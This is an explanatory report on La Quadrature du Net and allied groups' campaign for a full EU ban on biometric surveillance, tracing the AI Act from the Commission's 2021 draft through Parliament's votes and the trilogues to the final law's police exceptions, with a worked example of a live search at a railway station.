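# La Quadrature du Net and the campaign for a full ban on biometric surveillance in the EU AI Act

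## What did La Quadrature du Net want banned, and why without exceptions?

La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) is a French association that defends civil liberties in the digital world. It was founded in 2008 and opposes censorship and surveillance by states and companies, according to its *About us* page. It belongs to European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of more than 40 digital rights organisations. LQDN is also a partner in Reclaim Your Face, a European coalition that, according to EDRi, began in November 2020 to oppose the use of facial recognition and similar tools on people in public places. When the European Union began drafting its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, these groups asked for a ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, regardless of who used it or why.

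### The technologies

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by comparing their bodily data, usually the face, with a database. In a live (or "real-time") system, a camera films a street or a station entrance. Software finds each face, converts it into a string of numbers that describes its features, and compares that string with those of the people on a watchlist. If the similarity passes a threshold set by the operator, the system alerts an officer. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more people by mistake. The system checks every face because nobody knows beforehand whether a wanted person will walk by.

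Post identification applies the same comparison to recordings. For example, police take footage of a riot and compare the faces in it with a database days or months later.

Algorithmic video surveillance instead looks for objects, movements or behaviour, such as a bag that nobody picks up, a sudden surge in a crowd, or a person who stands still for too long. It can do this without checking a watchlist or naming anyone.

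### The Commission's proposal and LQDN's objections

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. A compilation by the AI-Regulation research chair, *Facial Recognition* (2021), reproduces the provisions on biometrics. Article 5 prohibited live remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces, unless it was strictly necessary for one of these objectives:

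- a search aimed at particular people who may be victims of a crime, such as missing children;
- the prevention of a terrorist attack, or of a concrete, serious and immediate danger to people's lives or physical safety;
- the detection, identification or prosecution of a suspect in any of 32 listed offences, if national law set a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A judge or an independent administrative authority had to authorise each use in advance, though in urgent cases police could start first and seek authorisation afterwards. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the persons sought. The exceptions applied only in member states that chose to write them into their own law.

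The draft's ban did not cover private companies or "post" identification, which is run on recorded footage. Gross (2021), a Commission official, gave an example of each in *AI Act proposal*, a presentation of the draft to national delegations. The Danish football club Brøndby scanned arriving fans to pick out those it had barred from the stadium, and police analysed footage after the G20 summit in Hamburg. The draft classed such systems as high-risk, which meant they were allowed if they met certain requirements. These included logging each search and having two people confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

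LQDN thought the draft needed a fundamental rewrite. One of the three main objections in its response, *AI Regulation*, was that exceptions this broad turned the prohibition into an authorisation. This overstates the legal text, because the draft did not oblige any state to allow anything, but it is more plausible as a political forecast. According to Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), no EU country had at that point explicitly legalised live facial recognition in public. A government that wanted to do so would now find the permitted purposes and the procedure already drafted.

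LQDN also attacked the distinction between live and post identification. It asked how scanning a crowd at once differed from scanning it a few hours later, and said that security industry lobbyists had long wanted the distinction because it left later scanning lawful. The Commission did have a reason for it, since officers sent towards someone by a live alert have little time to check whether the machine is right. But two EU privacy bodies shared LQDN's doubts when they reviewed the draft in June 2021. They were the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) states that intrusiveness does not always depend on timing. If police can identify everyone at a political protest afterwards, people may stay away just as they would from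 a live camera. The two bodies called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in public spaces.

La Quadrature du Net's last objection was that the Commission would let manufacturers certify their own products instead of banning them. This was accurate for most high-risk systems, including the lie detectors and predictive policing tools that LQDN had in mind, but only partly accurate for remote identification. Under Article 43 of the draft, as presented in *Facial Recognition*, the maker of a remote identification system needed an outside assessment unless it had fully applied official technical standards, in which case it could choose an internal check. Neither route would have answered LQDN's deeper objection, which was to surveillance systems themselves, however well made.

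### The demand and its supporters

In its recommendations on the draft, EDRi (2021) asked lawmakers to prohibit remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces "for any purpose". LQDN, EDRi and 51 other organisations turned this into specific amendments in an open letter to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) in May 2022, which Statewatch published as *EU* (2022). They wanted the ban to cover private as well as public actors and after-the-fact as well as live identification, and the draft's exceptions to be deleted. Unlocking a phone with one's face or using an electronic passport gate would remain legal. Under the signatories' proposed definition, a system would be "remote" if its camera could scan several people who might not know about it, and posting a warning notice would not change that.

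The coalition had meanwhile launched a European Citizens' Initiative, an official petition for a new EU law. If an initiative gathers one million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, the Commission must meet the organisers and respond formally, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* Collection ran from 17 February 2021 to 1 August 2022, and Reclaim Your Face's *How do we make a change?* gives a final count of 78,092, less than a twelfth of the requirement. In Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the organisers attributed part of their difficulty to refusing, on principle, to buy targeted advertising on social media, which they noted every initiative to reach a million signatures had used.

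EDRi gave a much larger number in *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), crediting the campaign with the support of eighty organisations and a quarter of a million people. The German MEP Patrick Breyer, who supported the campaign, described the same number as a petition of 250,000 citizens in his *Historic vote* (2023). Only three months earlier, the coalition had put itself at "close to 100 thousand" people in Reclaim Your Face's *France becomes the first European country to legalise biometric surveillance*. The quarter of a million must therefore count support in some wider sense than the official initiative's tally, but EDRi did not break it down.

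### The argument against any exception

The campaigners' reasoning starts from the fact that a live system has to compare everyone in a crowd with a watchlist to find one person. Police looking for a single suspect therefore also search thousands of people whom nobody suspects. The EDPB and EDPS saw a serious problem of proportionality in processing so many people's data to identify so few, and expected a severe effect on people's sense of being anonymous in public. A defender of the exceptions can reply that a comparison does a passer-by no harm if it finds no match and the system deletes it within a second. For Amnesty International, a partner in the campaign, searching people whom nobody suspects was reason enough to reject remote identification. Its adviser Mher Hakobyan said in a statement from Amnesty International UK that no technical or other fix could make it compatible with human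 rights law.

One of the campaigners' arguments against allowing even brief scans in an emergency is that the equipment, once in place, will run more or less permanently. The EDPB and EDPS expected the number of suspects to be almost always "high enough" to justify continuous use, and Patrick Breyer pointed out that many people are wanted on a judicial warrant at any given time. The Commission's examples lend this some support. Gross described police activating the system at strategic places some hours before a football match, or at a railway station when a murderer was thought to be on the train. Police can drive a mobile unit to a stadium, but they can hardly equip a string of stations in an afternoon, so the cameras and software would have to be there before the emergency.

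EDRi argued that the draft's third exception would have allowed cameras on every street to look for smugglers of exotic plants. Trafficking in endangered plant species is among the 32 offences, but "every street" is EDRi's extrapolation, because the draft also required a separate authorisation and geographical limits for each use.

The other prediction is that the permitted purposes will grow. The best evidence comes from related areas of French law. Duroy (2023), in *Big Brother is Watching the Olympic Games*, recalls that France declared a state of emergency on the night of the attacks of 13 November 2015, extended it six times, and ended it two years later only after moving most of its measures into ordinary law. Within weeks of the attacks, the authorities had used the new house arrest powers against climate activists during the COP21 summit in Paris, and the country's highest courts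 accepted this. A more direct case is Hungary in 2025. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*, cites face recognition around Budapest Pride as proof that governments can turn such systems against whole groups.

These episodes show that the purposes of surveillance can expand, but not that they always will. The Reclaim Your Face coalition itself lists plans that were abandoned, including a surveillance bill that the Portuguese government withdrew and a behaviour-analysis project that the authorities in Karlsruhe dropped. Most of the coalition's victories, however, stopped a plan before it started, which fits the campaigners' view that the time to refuse surveillance is before it is installed.

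### False matches: an illustration

Accuracy provides a separate argument, and a small invented example shows its force and its limits. Suppose that a live system scans 100,000 people at a station, that exactly one of them is on the watchlist, and that the system wrongly matches 0.1% of the others to somebody on the list. The expected number of false alerts is

99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100.

If the system also recognises the wanted person, police receive about 101 alerts, of which one is correct. About 99% of the alerts are false, even though the software correctly ignored 99.9% of the innocent passers-by. Each side in the debate tends to quote the percentage that suits it. Patrick Breyer gives no source for his claim of false alarm rates "as high as 99%", but a system with a very low error rate per face can produce such a figure when wanted people are rare. Duroy cites a similar calculation for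 terrorism, in which 99.91% of the people whom facial recognition identifies as terrorists are not terrorists.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the crowd included fifty wanted people instead of one, about a third of the alerts would be right. If better software wrongly matched one passer-by in 6,000 instead of one in 1,000, the imaginary station would see about 17 false alerts instead of 100. That number would rise again if police lowered the threshold to catch more of the wanted people.

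An argument based on accuracy therefore weakens as the technology improves, and a ban that rested on it alone would eventually lose its justification. The objection that everyone gets scanned would still apply, because even a perfect system would have compared 99,999 people with a list of suspects.

### The case for exceptions

The Commission's defence is strongest in the situations that Gross presented. Live identification might quickly find a kidnapped child. If there are credible indications of a terrorist attack on a particular match, cameras at the approaches might pick out the attackers before they get inside. The technology might also help police catch a murderer travelling from Madrid to Barcelona when they know roughly where he will get off. In each case police need to act fast, and searching the recordings the next day is no substitute. The intrusion on everyone else is real but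 short, and an independent authority has to agree that it is necessary and proportionate. A ban without exceptions means telling the child's parents that a tool exists and that police may not use it, even with a judge's approval. That is hard for legislators to accept, which explains much of the resistance the campaign met.

The campaigners mostly did not dispute that live identification could find the child. EDRi answered that exceptions for missing children and terrorism are much broader than they sound, because police can cite either at almost any time. It added that the security industry had shown no public evidence that its systems keep people safer. Patrick Breyer went further and said that live biometric surveillance had never prevented a terrorist attack, but he offered no source for this sweeping claim. La Quadrature du Net said that the security industry and its political allies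 had been asking for these same exceptions for years. That may well be true, but it shows only who benefits from the argument, not whether the argument is sound.

The exceptions could stay narrow if judges refused weak requests and limited police to a few hours and a few streets, but if judges approved nearly everything, LQDN would be close to right in calling the ban an authorisation. In 2021 there was no record of how judges would decide, because no member state had yet operated such a scheme. The campaigners did not want to try one, arguing that a surveillance network is hard to remove once a country has paid for it.

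### The Olympics law

Events in France then widened the demand. In March 2023 the National Assembly adopted Article 7 of a law on the 2024 Paris Olympics, which gave algorithmic video surveillance a legal basis for the first time in any EU country. Duroy notes that some French cities were already using it without one, Toulouse since 2016. The bill described the measure as an experiment, ending on 31 December 2024, for large sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious threats to safety. The software would look for things such as abandoned bags and suspicious crowd movements, according to Biometric Update's *France adopts AI surveillance bill ahead of 2024 Olympics, drawing controversy*. Philippe Latombe, a member of the Assembly, defended the bill by citing its safeguards, under which only companies that followed French and EU rules and kept the data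 in France could supply the software.

The government maintained that none of this was biometric, and the bill ruled out facial recognition and any processing of biometric data. LQDN called that a lie, arguing in *France becomes the first European country to legalize biometric surveillance* that the software constantly analyses and classifies bodies, gestures and gait, which are biometric data by any ordinary understanding.

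The dispute is over what counts as biometric data. EU data protection law, and later the Commission's draft AI Act, counted data on physical or behavioural characteristics as biometric only if they "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Software that measures the density of a crowd does not do that. Duroy argues that software that spots suspicious behaviour does, because it has to isolate an individual from the crowd, and this amounts to unique identification whether or not anyone learns the person's name. Her reading is persuasive for a system that follows one person from camera to camera, but much less so for one that detects abandoned bags. She also reports that standing still for more than 300 seconds can count as suspicious. That rule would pick out homeless people in particular, a harm that does not depend on whether the data are defined as biometric.

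LQDN worried that, if the French government was right about the word "biometric", the EU could ban every form of remote biometric identification without affecting the cameras in Paris. It also feared that the law would open the way to facial recognition and the automated analysis of sound. It therefore promised to fight for a European ban covering the analysis of behaviour as well as the identification of people. In June 2023, the European Parliament narrowly rejected an amendment to that effect in a plenary vote.

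## How close did Parliament come to a full ban, and what was lost in the trilogues?

HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists the vote on behaviour analysis among more than two dozen that MEPs held on the AI Act on 14 June 2023. MEPs then adopted Parliament's position as a whole by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It included a complete ban on live identification in public and a ban on most post identification. To turn this into law, Parliament needed the agreement of the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. The two sides settled the text in "trilogues", closed meetings at which the Commission assists, where Parliament gave up much of its position on police use.

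### Parliament's five bans

Negotiators from all seven political groups had worked on the text for a year and a half, and two committees approved it on 11 May. EDRi counted five bans on biometric systems in it, which also appear in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the official summary of the vote:

- live remote identification in publicly accessible spaces, by anyone and for any purpose;
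- post identification on footage of such spaces, except by police who are investigating a serious crime and have a judge's authorisation;
- biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics such as race, gender or religion;
- emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education;
- the untargeted collection ("scraping") of facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases.

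The exception for post identification was narrow. Its wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that set the institutions' drafts side by side for the last round of talks. Police needed a judge's approval beforehand, and the search had to be targeted and connected to a crime that had already taken place. The offence also had to fall under Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers serious cross-border crime such as terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime. Under these rules, Brøndby could no longer have scanned arriving football fans. The Hamburg police could have searched their G20 footage only for offences in the treaty's categories, which do not include ordinary rioting.

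The campaigners had demanded more, and EDRi was disappointed that Parliament had not banned retrospective identification entirely. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who steered the act through Parliament with the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, thought that requiring a court's permission made the text balanced.

### The votes on live identification and behaviour

According to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’*, the exception was a concession to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament. The EPP therefore surprised the other groups when, a week before the plenary vote, it tabled amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions for live identification as well. The French EPP member Geoffroy Didier accused his opponents of putting ideology before the protection of children. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat,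 answered that criminals who wanted to hide would manage to, and that innocent people would suffer the consequences.

Parliament rejected all of these amendments, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported. EDRi put the majorities in the separate votes on biometrics at 38 to 94, in a chamber of 705 members. Benifei said a very large majority of the EPP then voted for the text anyway. The 499 votes in favour therefore measure support for the AI Act in general. Support for a ban on live biometric identification without exceptions was much smaller, which weakened Parliament's position in the talks that began that evening.

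The ban on behaviour analysis, which LQDN had sought since the Olympics law, was not in the committees' text and needed a majority of its own. The amendment's sponsors argued that software that reports "abnormal behaviour" trains people to conform and wrongly flags countless law-abiding citizens (European Parliament, 2023). They also pointed out that Parliament had called for such a ban in an earlier resolution.

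On the day of the vote, Patrick Breyer reported 277 votes for the ban, 306 against and 38 abstentions, a gap of 29. EDRi gave no totals but put the margin at 27. The difference remains unexplained, but on either figure the ban would have passed if fifteen opponents had switched sides.

### La Quadrature du Net's part

After the open letter of May 2022, LQDN's own part in the Brussels campaign is documented at two points. The first is a meeting in Parliament that ten MEPs from several groups hosted on 8 November 2022. Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU’s AI Act doesn’t satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance* gives the date. LQDN was the last of five organisations to present, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*.

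Benifei told the meeting he would do his best to obtain a complete ban, covering public and private users and both live and later identification. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who followed the act for her group, was less confident. She warned that governments wanted these tools for what they called good causes, that only Germany opposed them in the Council, and that the organisations would have to build public pressure at home. Breyer wrote that the event ended with several commitments not to accept a deal with the Council unless it banned biometric mass surveillance. LQDN was speaking to people who would have a say in the outcome, but most of them already favoured a ban, and there is no evidence that its presentation changed anyone's position.

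EDRi's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) is dated 8 December, the last day of the talks. LQDN was one of 70 organisations that signed it, along with 34 individual experts. They urged lawmakers to reject the governments' demands on police AI and wrote that no deal could be worth "legitimising digital tools of oppression".

Other groups did most of the documented lobbying between these dates. In July 2023, EDRi, Access Now and eleven other organisations drafted a statement demanding a ban on live and retrospective identification "by all actors, without exception". More than 150 organisations signed it, but LQDN is not on the list that Statewatch reproduced. LQDN is also not among the twelve signatories of Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), an October letter asking Benifei and Tudorache to defend Parliament's position.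 A week before the final talks, 16 organisations sent the governments a further appeal, EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023).

As a member of EDRi, LQDN may well have supported this work in ways that left no public record, but it would be wrong to credit it with statements that others wrote and signed.

### What the governments wanted

The Council had adopted its position on 6 December 2022, four weeks after the meeting in Parliament. It widened the Commission's exceptions for live identification so that police could also use it against threats to health or critical infrastructure, and to pursue offences outside the Commission's list of 32 if the maximum sentence was at least five years. EDRi noted that Germany and Austria openly disagreed with such wide use, but the Council's vote was unanimous.

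In November 2023, Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated on the governments' behalf. In a note to the other governments, it acknowledged their "very limited flexibilities" on the prohibitions and proposed a compromise. The list of offences would shrink from 32 to 13, and each would have to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Police would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a live system, and states would have to report on its use.

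*The Member States' Wish List*, an article by Henning on the German news site netzpolitik.org, made public the text that the Council then put forward in the December talks. The Council's text differed from Parliament's position as follows.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Council's text, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned for law enforcement, except to find victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people wanted for any of 19 kinds of offence |
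| Post identification | Banned, except for police with a judge's prior authorisation in cases of serious cross-border crime | Allowed as a high-risk use, with a duty to notify the authorities |
| Categorisation by sensitive characteristics | Banned, except for approved therapy with consent | Banned, unless the characteristic has a direct link with a specific crime or threat |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
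| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Banned | Banned |

The December text was stricter than the Spanish proposal of November in one respect. It let only a judge authorise live identification, whereas the earlier draft had also let an independent administrative authority do so. In other respects it was looser. It added six kinds of offence to the list, including arson, computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods. It also required a terrorist threat to be "foreseeable", where the November draft had required it to be imminent. This was a considerable change because a government can foresee a threat to a summit or a Christmas market for weeks, and the campaigners had warned that this could lead to continuous use.

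### The governments' reasons

The Spanish note gave a general justification, that police must be able to continue using AI in their "vital work". More specific reasons emerged in January 2025, when the journalists' network Investigate Europe published *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), based on an analysis of more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors.

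France made its clearest argument about categorisation in a paper of 24 November 2023. It argued that police should still be able to search for a person who expresses a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, if that person is involved in violent extremism or presents a terrorist risk. Police have a real need for such searches, because a badge may be all that a witness remembers of an attacker. But software that searches footage for the badge will also find everyone else who wears it, most of whom have only expressed a belief or opinion.

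The French delegation also made an industrial argument, warning on 15 November that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" without wider permission to use these technologies. Denmark said any ban should be proportionate and apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia also criticised extending the prohibitions to law enforcement.

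In late November, the ambassadors of France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of offences for which live identification would be allowed, which may explain why the list grew again before the Council tabled its text. Greece, where many migrants enter the EU, demanded that prisons and border zones be exempt from any ban.

France cared most about another clause, the exclusion of security and defence from the AI Act. At a meeting on 18 November 2022, its representative said that this exclusion "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Finland, later supported this. The act does not apply to uses of AI that count as national security, so neither the ban nor the duty to ask a judge covers them. The December text left national security to the member states, whatever kind of body carried out the task.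 A source in Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this had been one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

The article's headline presents France as the leader, and the documents the article quotes support this on national security and categorisation. They also show that Parliament faced many other governments with different priorities, so it would probably have lost its position even if France had held back.

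Police forces had also lobbied the governments. Some member states responded to police concerns by arguing for a separate law on AI in law enforcement, according to *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement*, an article in the criminal law journal eucrim. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* describes the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers from the member states. According to an internal document that Statewatch obtained, the group's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics. The Council's position did move in the direction the police wanted, though lobbyists tend to overrate their own influence.

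### The talks of 6 to 8 December

Four trilogues between June and October had settled many of the act's technical provisions, but not the prohibitions or the exceptions for police. The fifth began on Wednesday 6 December. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that a first session of 22 hours produced a provisional agreement on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. An official who was in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators turned to the prohibitions only at six in the morning, when everyone was exhausted.

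Parliament's side was divided. Henning, relying on reports by the news site Euractiv, writes that Tudorache apparently supported the Council's demands at least part of the time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. The Spanish government wanted to finish before the European elections of 2024 and before Hungary took over the presidency later that year. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed the Council's text, and Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more prohibitions.

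The two sides announced a deal on Friday 8 December, after more than 30 hours of negotiation. Parliament had given up its outright ban on live identification and accepted exceptions for police. The final list had 16 offences, between the 13 Spain had proposed in November and the 19 in the Council's text. The ban left out private companies, which Parliament had wanted to include. Police and border authorities could still use emotion recognition. But Henning's first impression was that Parliament had kept its ban on categorising people by sensitive characteristics.

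Parliament also seemed to have won a concession on post identification, which the Council had wanted to allow with little more than a notification. Under the compromise, as Henning described it, police could use it only to search for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. He added that the exact meaning was still unclear because officials from the three institutions had yet to write the legal text.

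### The limit on post identification disappears

The limit was dropped during drafting. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*, citing Politico, reports that the changes were already in the full text that the Council drew up on 22 December, two weeks after the deal. Hahn protested publicly in January. In Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024), she called it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had produced a text that departed from the trilogue agreement on crucial points.

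The wording had changed over three versions. Parliament's text of June 2023 required a judge's prior permission and a serious cross-border crime that had already happened. The compromise of 8 December still required a serious crime. The pre-final text, which leaked on 22 January 2024 according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online*, dropped the word "serious", so any criminal offence was enough.

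The practical difference is large. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, MEP Patrick Breyer pointed out that police could now run facial recognition on CCTV recordings to pursue graffiti sprayers for property damage, or homeless people for trespassing. The Reclaim Your Face coalition also objected that a vague link to the "threat" of a crime could now justify a search, in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*, a statement that LQDN republished on its website.

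Hahn's complaint that police could now act without court approval was only partly right. The leaked text still required an authorisation in many cases, but an administrative authority could grant it instead of a judge, and police could request it up to 48 hours late. They needed none for the initial identification of a suspect. The text was still stricter than the Council's December version, which required no authorisation for retrospective identification.

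Reclaim Your Face recalled that the Spanish negotiators had promised to change nothing of substance after 8 December. It attributed the change to pressure from the governments, reportedly led by France. There is good evidence that the limit existed and was later removed, because Henning described it in December and Breyer and Hahn, who sat in different political groups, both objected to its removal. The evidence for France's role is weaker, because the coalition relied on press reports, and the documents that Maggiore and colleagues quote on biometrics date from before the deal. Parliament's own negotiators accepted the new wording, and all 27 governments endorsed it on 2 February 2024.

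## What does the final law forbid, and what may police still do?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(h) has banned the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions. The ban covers only use, so companies may still sell these systems, even in countries where the police may not use them.

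The act leaves several terms vague. The main official guide to their meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). These guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation of the act.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies only to live, remote systems used for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. If any of these elements is missing, other rules apply.

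A system is live if it films, compares and identifies people without "a significant delay". The act sets no number of minutes, but it counts "limited short delays" as live so that police cannot avoid the ban by briefly delaying footage. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where they were filmed. Using software to check concertgoers as they arrive is therefore live identification, while running the same software on the entrance footage after an incident at the concert is post identification.

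This test works less well at a railway station, where a passenger may be gone five minutes after passing a camera. Taken literally, it would let police run the software ten minutes behind the cameras and call it post identification. A court would probably object, since the act counts identification after a short delay as live to prevent this. The Commission leaves cases in between to be judged individually.

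A system is "remote" if it identifies people without their active involvement. Surveillance cameras on the ceiling of a metro station are remote, but a ticket gate that passengers approach to have their faces read is not. Under the guidelines, telling people about the cameras does not make them actively involved. La Quadrature du Net and its allies had asked for the same rule in their 2022 open letter.

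A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, even if it is privately owned or requires a ticket. This includes stations, stadiums and shops, but not websites, prisons, border checkpoints or most workplaces with controlled entry. Greece had wanted whole border zones exempted but got only part of that, because the street leading to a checkpoint normally still counts as public.

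Law enforcement includes preventing and investigating crimes, carrying out sentences and protecting public security. The ban can also cover a private body that acts on behalf of the police. It covers a transport company that scans passengers on police instructions, but not one that looks for thieves on its own behalf.

### The three exceptions

First, police may search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. The guidelines give the example of a child whose kidnapper is believed to be moving them by car. Even then, police must define the area and duration of the search.

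The second exception is for preventing certain threats. A threat to life or physical safety must be specific, substantial and imminent. The European Commission gives the example of a former student about to attack his old university, when police know both the target and the weapons. A terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable", wording that the Council put forward in December 2023. The guidelines narrow this somewhat by saying that the threat must be of an attack, not of terrorism in general, and that its assessment should not depend on national alert levels, of which France has three and the Netherlands five. On this reading, a government could not turn on the cameras just by raising its alert level, but it could keep them on for a long time if it had credible intelligence of a threat to a particular Christmas market.

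The third exception lets police locate or identify people suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years. The 16 entries are:

- terrorism, sabotage, and the hijacking of aircraft or ships;
- trafficking in people, drugs, weapons, human organs or nuclear material;
- murder and grievous bodily injury, rape, the sexual exploitation of children, and kidnapping or hostage-taking;
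- organised or armed robbery;
- environmental crime;
- crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court;
- participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of these offences.

Shoplifting is not on the list, so police may not scan a crowd for a shoplifter. "Environmental crime" is the vaguest entry, and EDRi's example of exotic plant smugglers might still qualify under it in a country that punishes them severely enough. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, predicts that practice will differ considerably between countries because national criminal law defines the offences.

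### A live search at a railway station

Suppose a man robs a jeweller's shop at gunpoint on Monday. Police know who he is and have a good photograph. On Tuesday an informant tells them the robber will leave the city by train the next morning, and they want to use cameras at the station entrances to identify him. This would be live, remote identification in a public place for law enforcement, so police need an exception and must meet the conditions in Article 5(2) to (7).

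Armed robbery is in Annex II and will rarely fall below the four-year threshold. The country must also have a law that allows live identification for this purpose and lists armed robbery among the offences it covers. Without such a law, the search is illegal and no judge can authorise it. A country that adopts one must notify the Commission within 30 days, and may set stricter rules than the act does.

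Before using the system, police must assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment describes how long and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, and how staff will supervise it. Police must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency they may register late, but Article 5(2) has no similar exception for the assessment, so a force that wants to react to sudden tips has to prepare one in advance. Article 27 provides for a Commission template to help with the assessment, but police do not have to wait for it. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing before the template was published, expected the assessments to depend on it.

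Next, police need permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority. They might ask to scan the entrances of this station from six in the morning until noon. Objective evidence or clear indications must satisfy the judge that the search is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and targets are strictly limited. To test whether the search is necessary, she might ask why officers with a photograph could not stand at the doors instead.

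Article 5(2) also allows the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". This should stop police from adding everyone with an outstanding warrant to the watchlist while the cameras are running, although the Future of Privacy Forum notes an exception for terrorist threats. A shorter watchlist produces fewer false alerts. The invented station described earlier produced about 100 per 100,000 passers-by. If its watchlist had 1,000 faces, each equally likely to cause a false match, cutting it to one face would reduce the false alerts to about 0.1.

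If the tip arrives only half an hour before the train leaves, police may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines allow this only when it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission first. If the judge refuses, police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. Article 5 does not settle what happens to a man they have already arrested, so that depends on national criminal procedure.

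Police may not arrest the man solely because the system reports a match, since the act forbids basing any decision with an adverse legal effect only on the system's output. The act's rules for high-risk systems also require two qualified people to confirm the match separately. Under Article 14(5), however, national law can exempt police from this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

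Finally, police must notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act. Both send the Commission yearly reports that include the number of requests for permission decided and their results, and the Commission publishes combined figures. These could eventually show whether judges refuse weak requests.

### The same search a day later

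If the tip instead arrives too late, and on Thursday police run the software on Wednesday's recording to find out which train the man took, this is post identification because he has long since left the station. The ban does not apply, and Article 26(10) sets looser conditions.

| | Live search on Wednesday | Search of the recording on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | In Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
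| National law | Must specifically allow live identification | The AI Act requires no specific law, but data protection law requires a legal basis |
| Permission | From a judge or an independent administrative authority | From a judge or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review |
| Late request | Within 24 hours, only in urgent cases | Within 48 hours, even if the case is not urgent |
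| Reporting | Notification of every use | A record in the police file and an annual report |

Police are exempt from seeking permission for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect only if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The exemption does not apply here, because they already know who the robber is. If they had only a picture from the shop's camera, they could compare it with a database of photographs without permission. This is probably one of the most useful applications of facial recognition in ordinary investigations, so the exemption is large.

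As with live systems, police still may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the software's output. If the authority refuses permission, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They must also follow the general duties in the European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), such as assigning oversight to competent and trained staff.

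Article 26(10) also forbids untargeted use without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or the search for a specific missing person. One smashed window at a demonstration would be enough to establish that link. But each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence, so a court could allow police to look for the person who broke the window and still forbid them to identify everyone who marched.

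### Uses outside the ban

The ban does not apply when the football club Brøndby scans arriving fans on its own behalf, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Future of Privacy Forum points to cases connected with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, in which the Dutch and Italian data protection authorities imposed large fines. The Dutch authority did not accept fighting crime as a lawful basis for processing biometric data.

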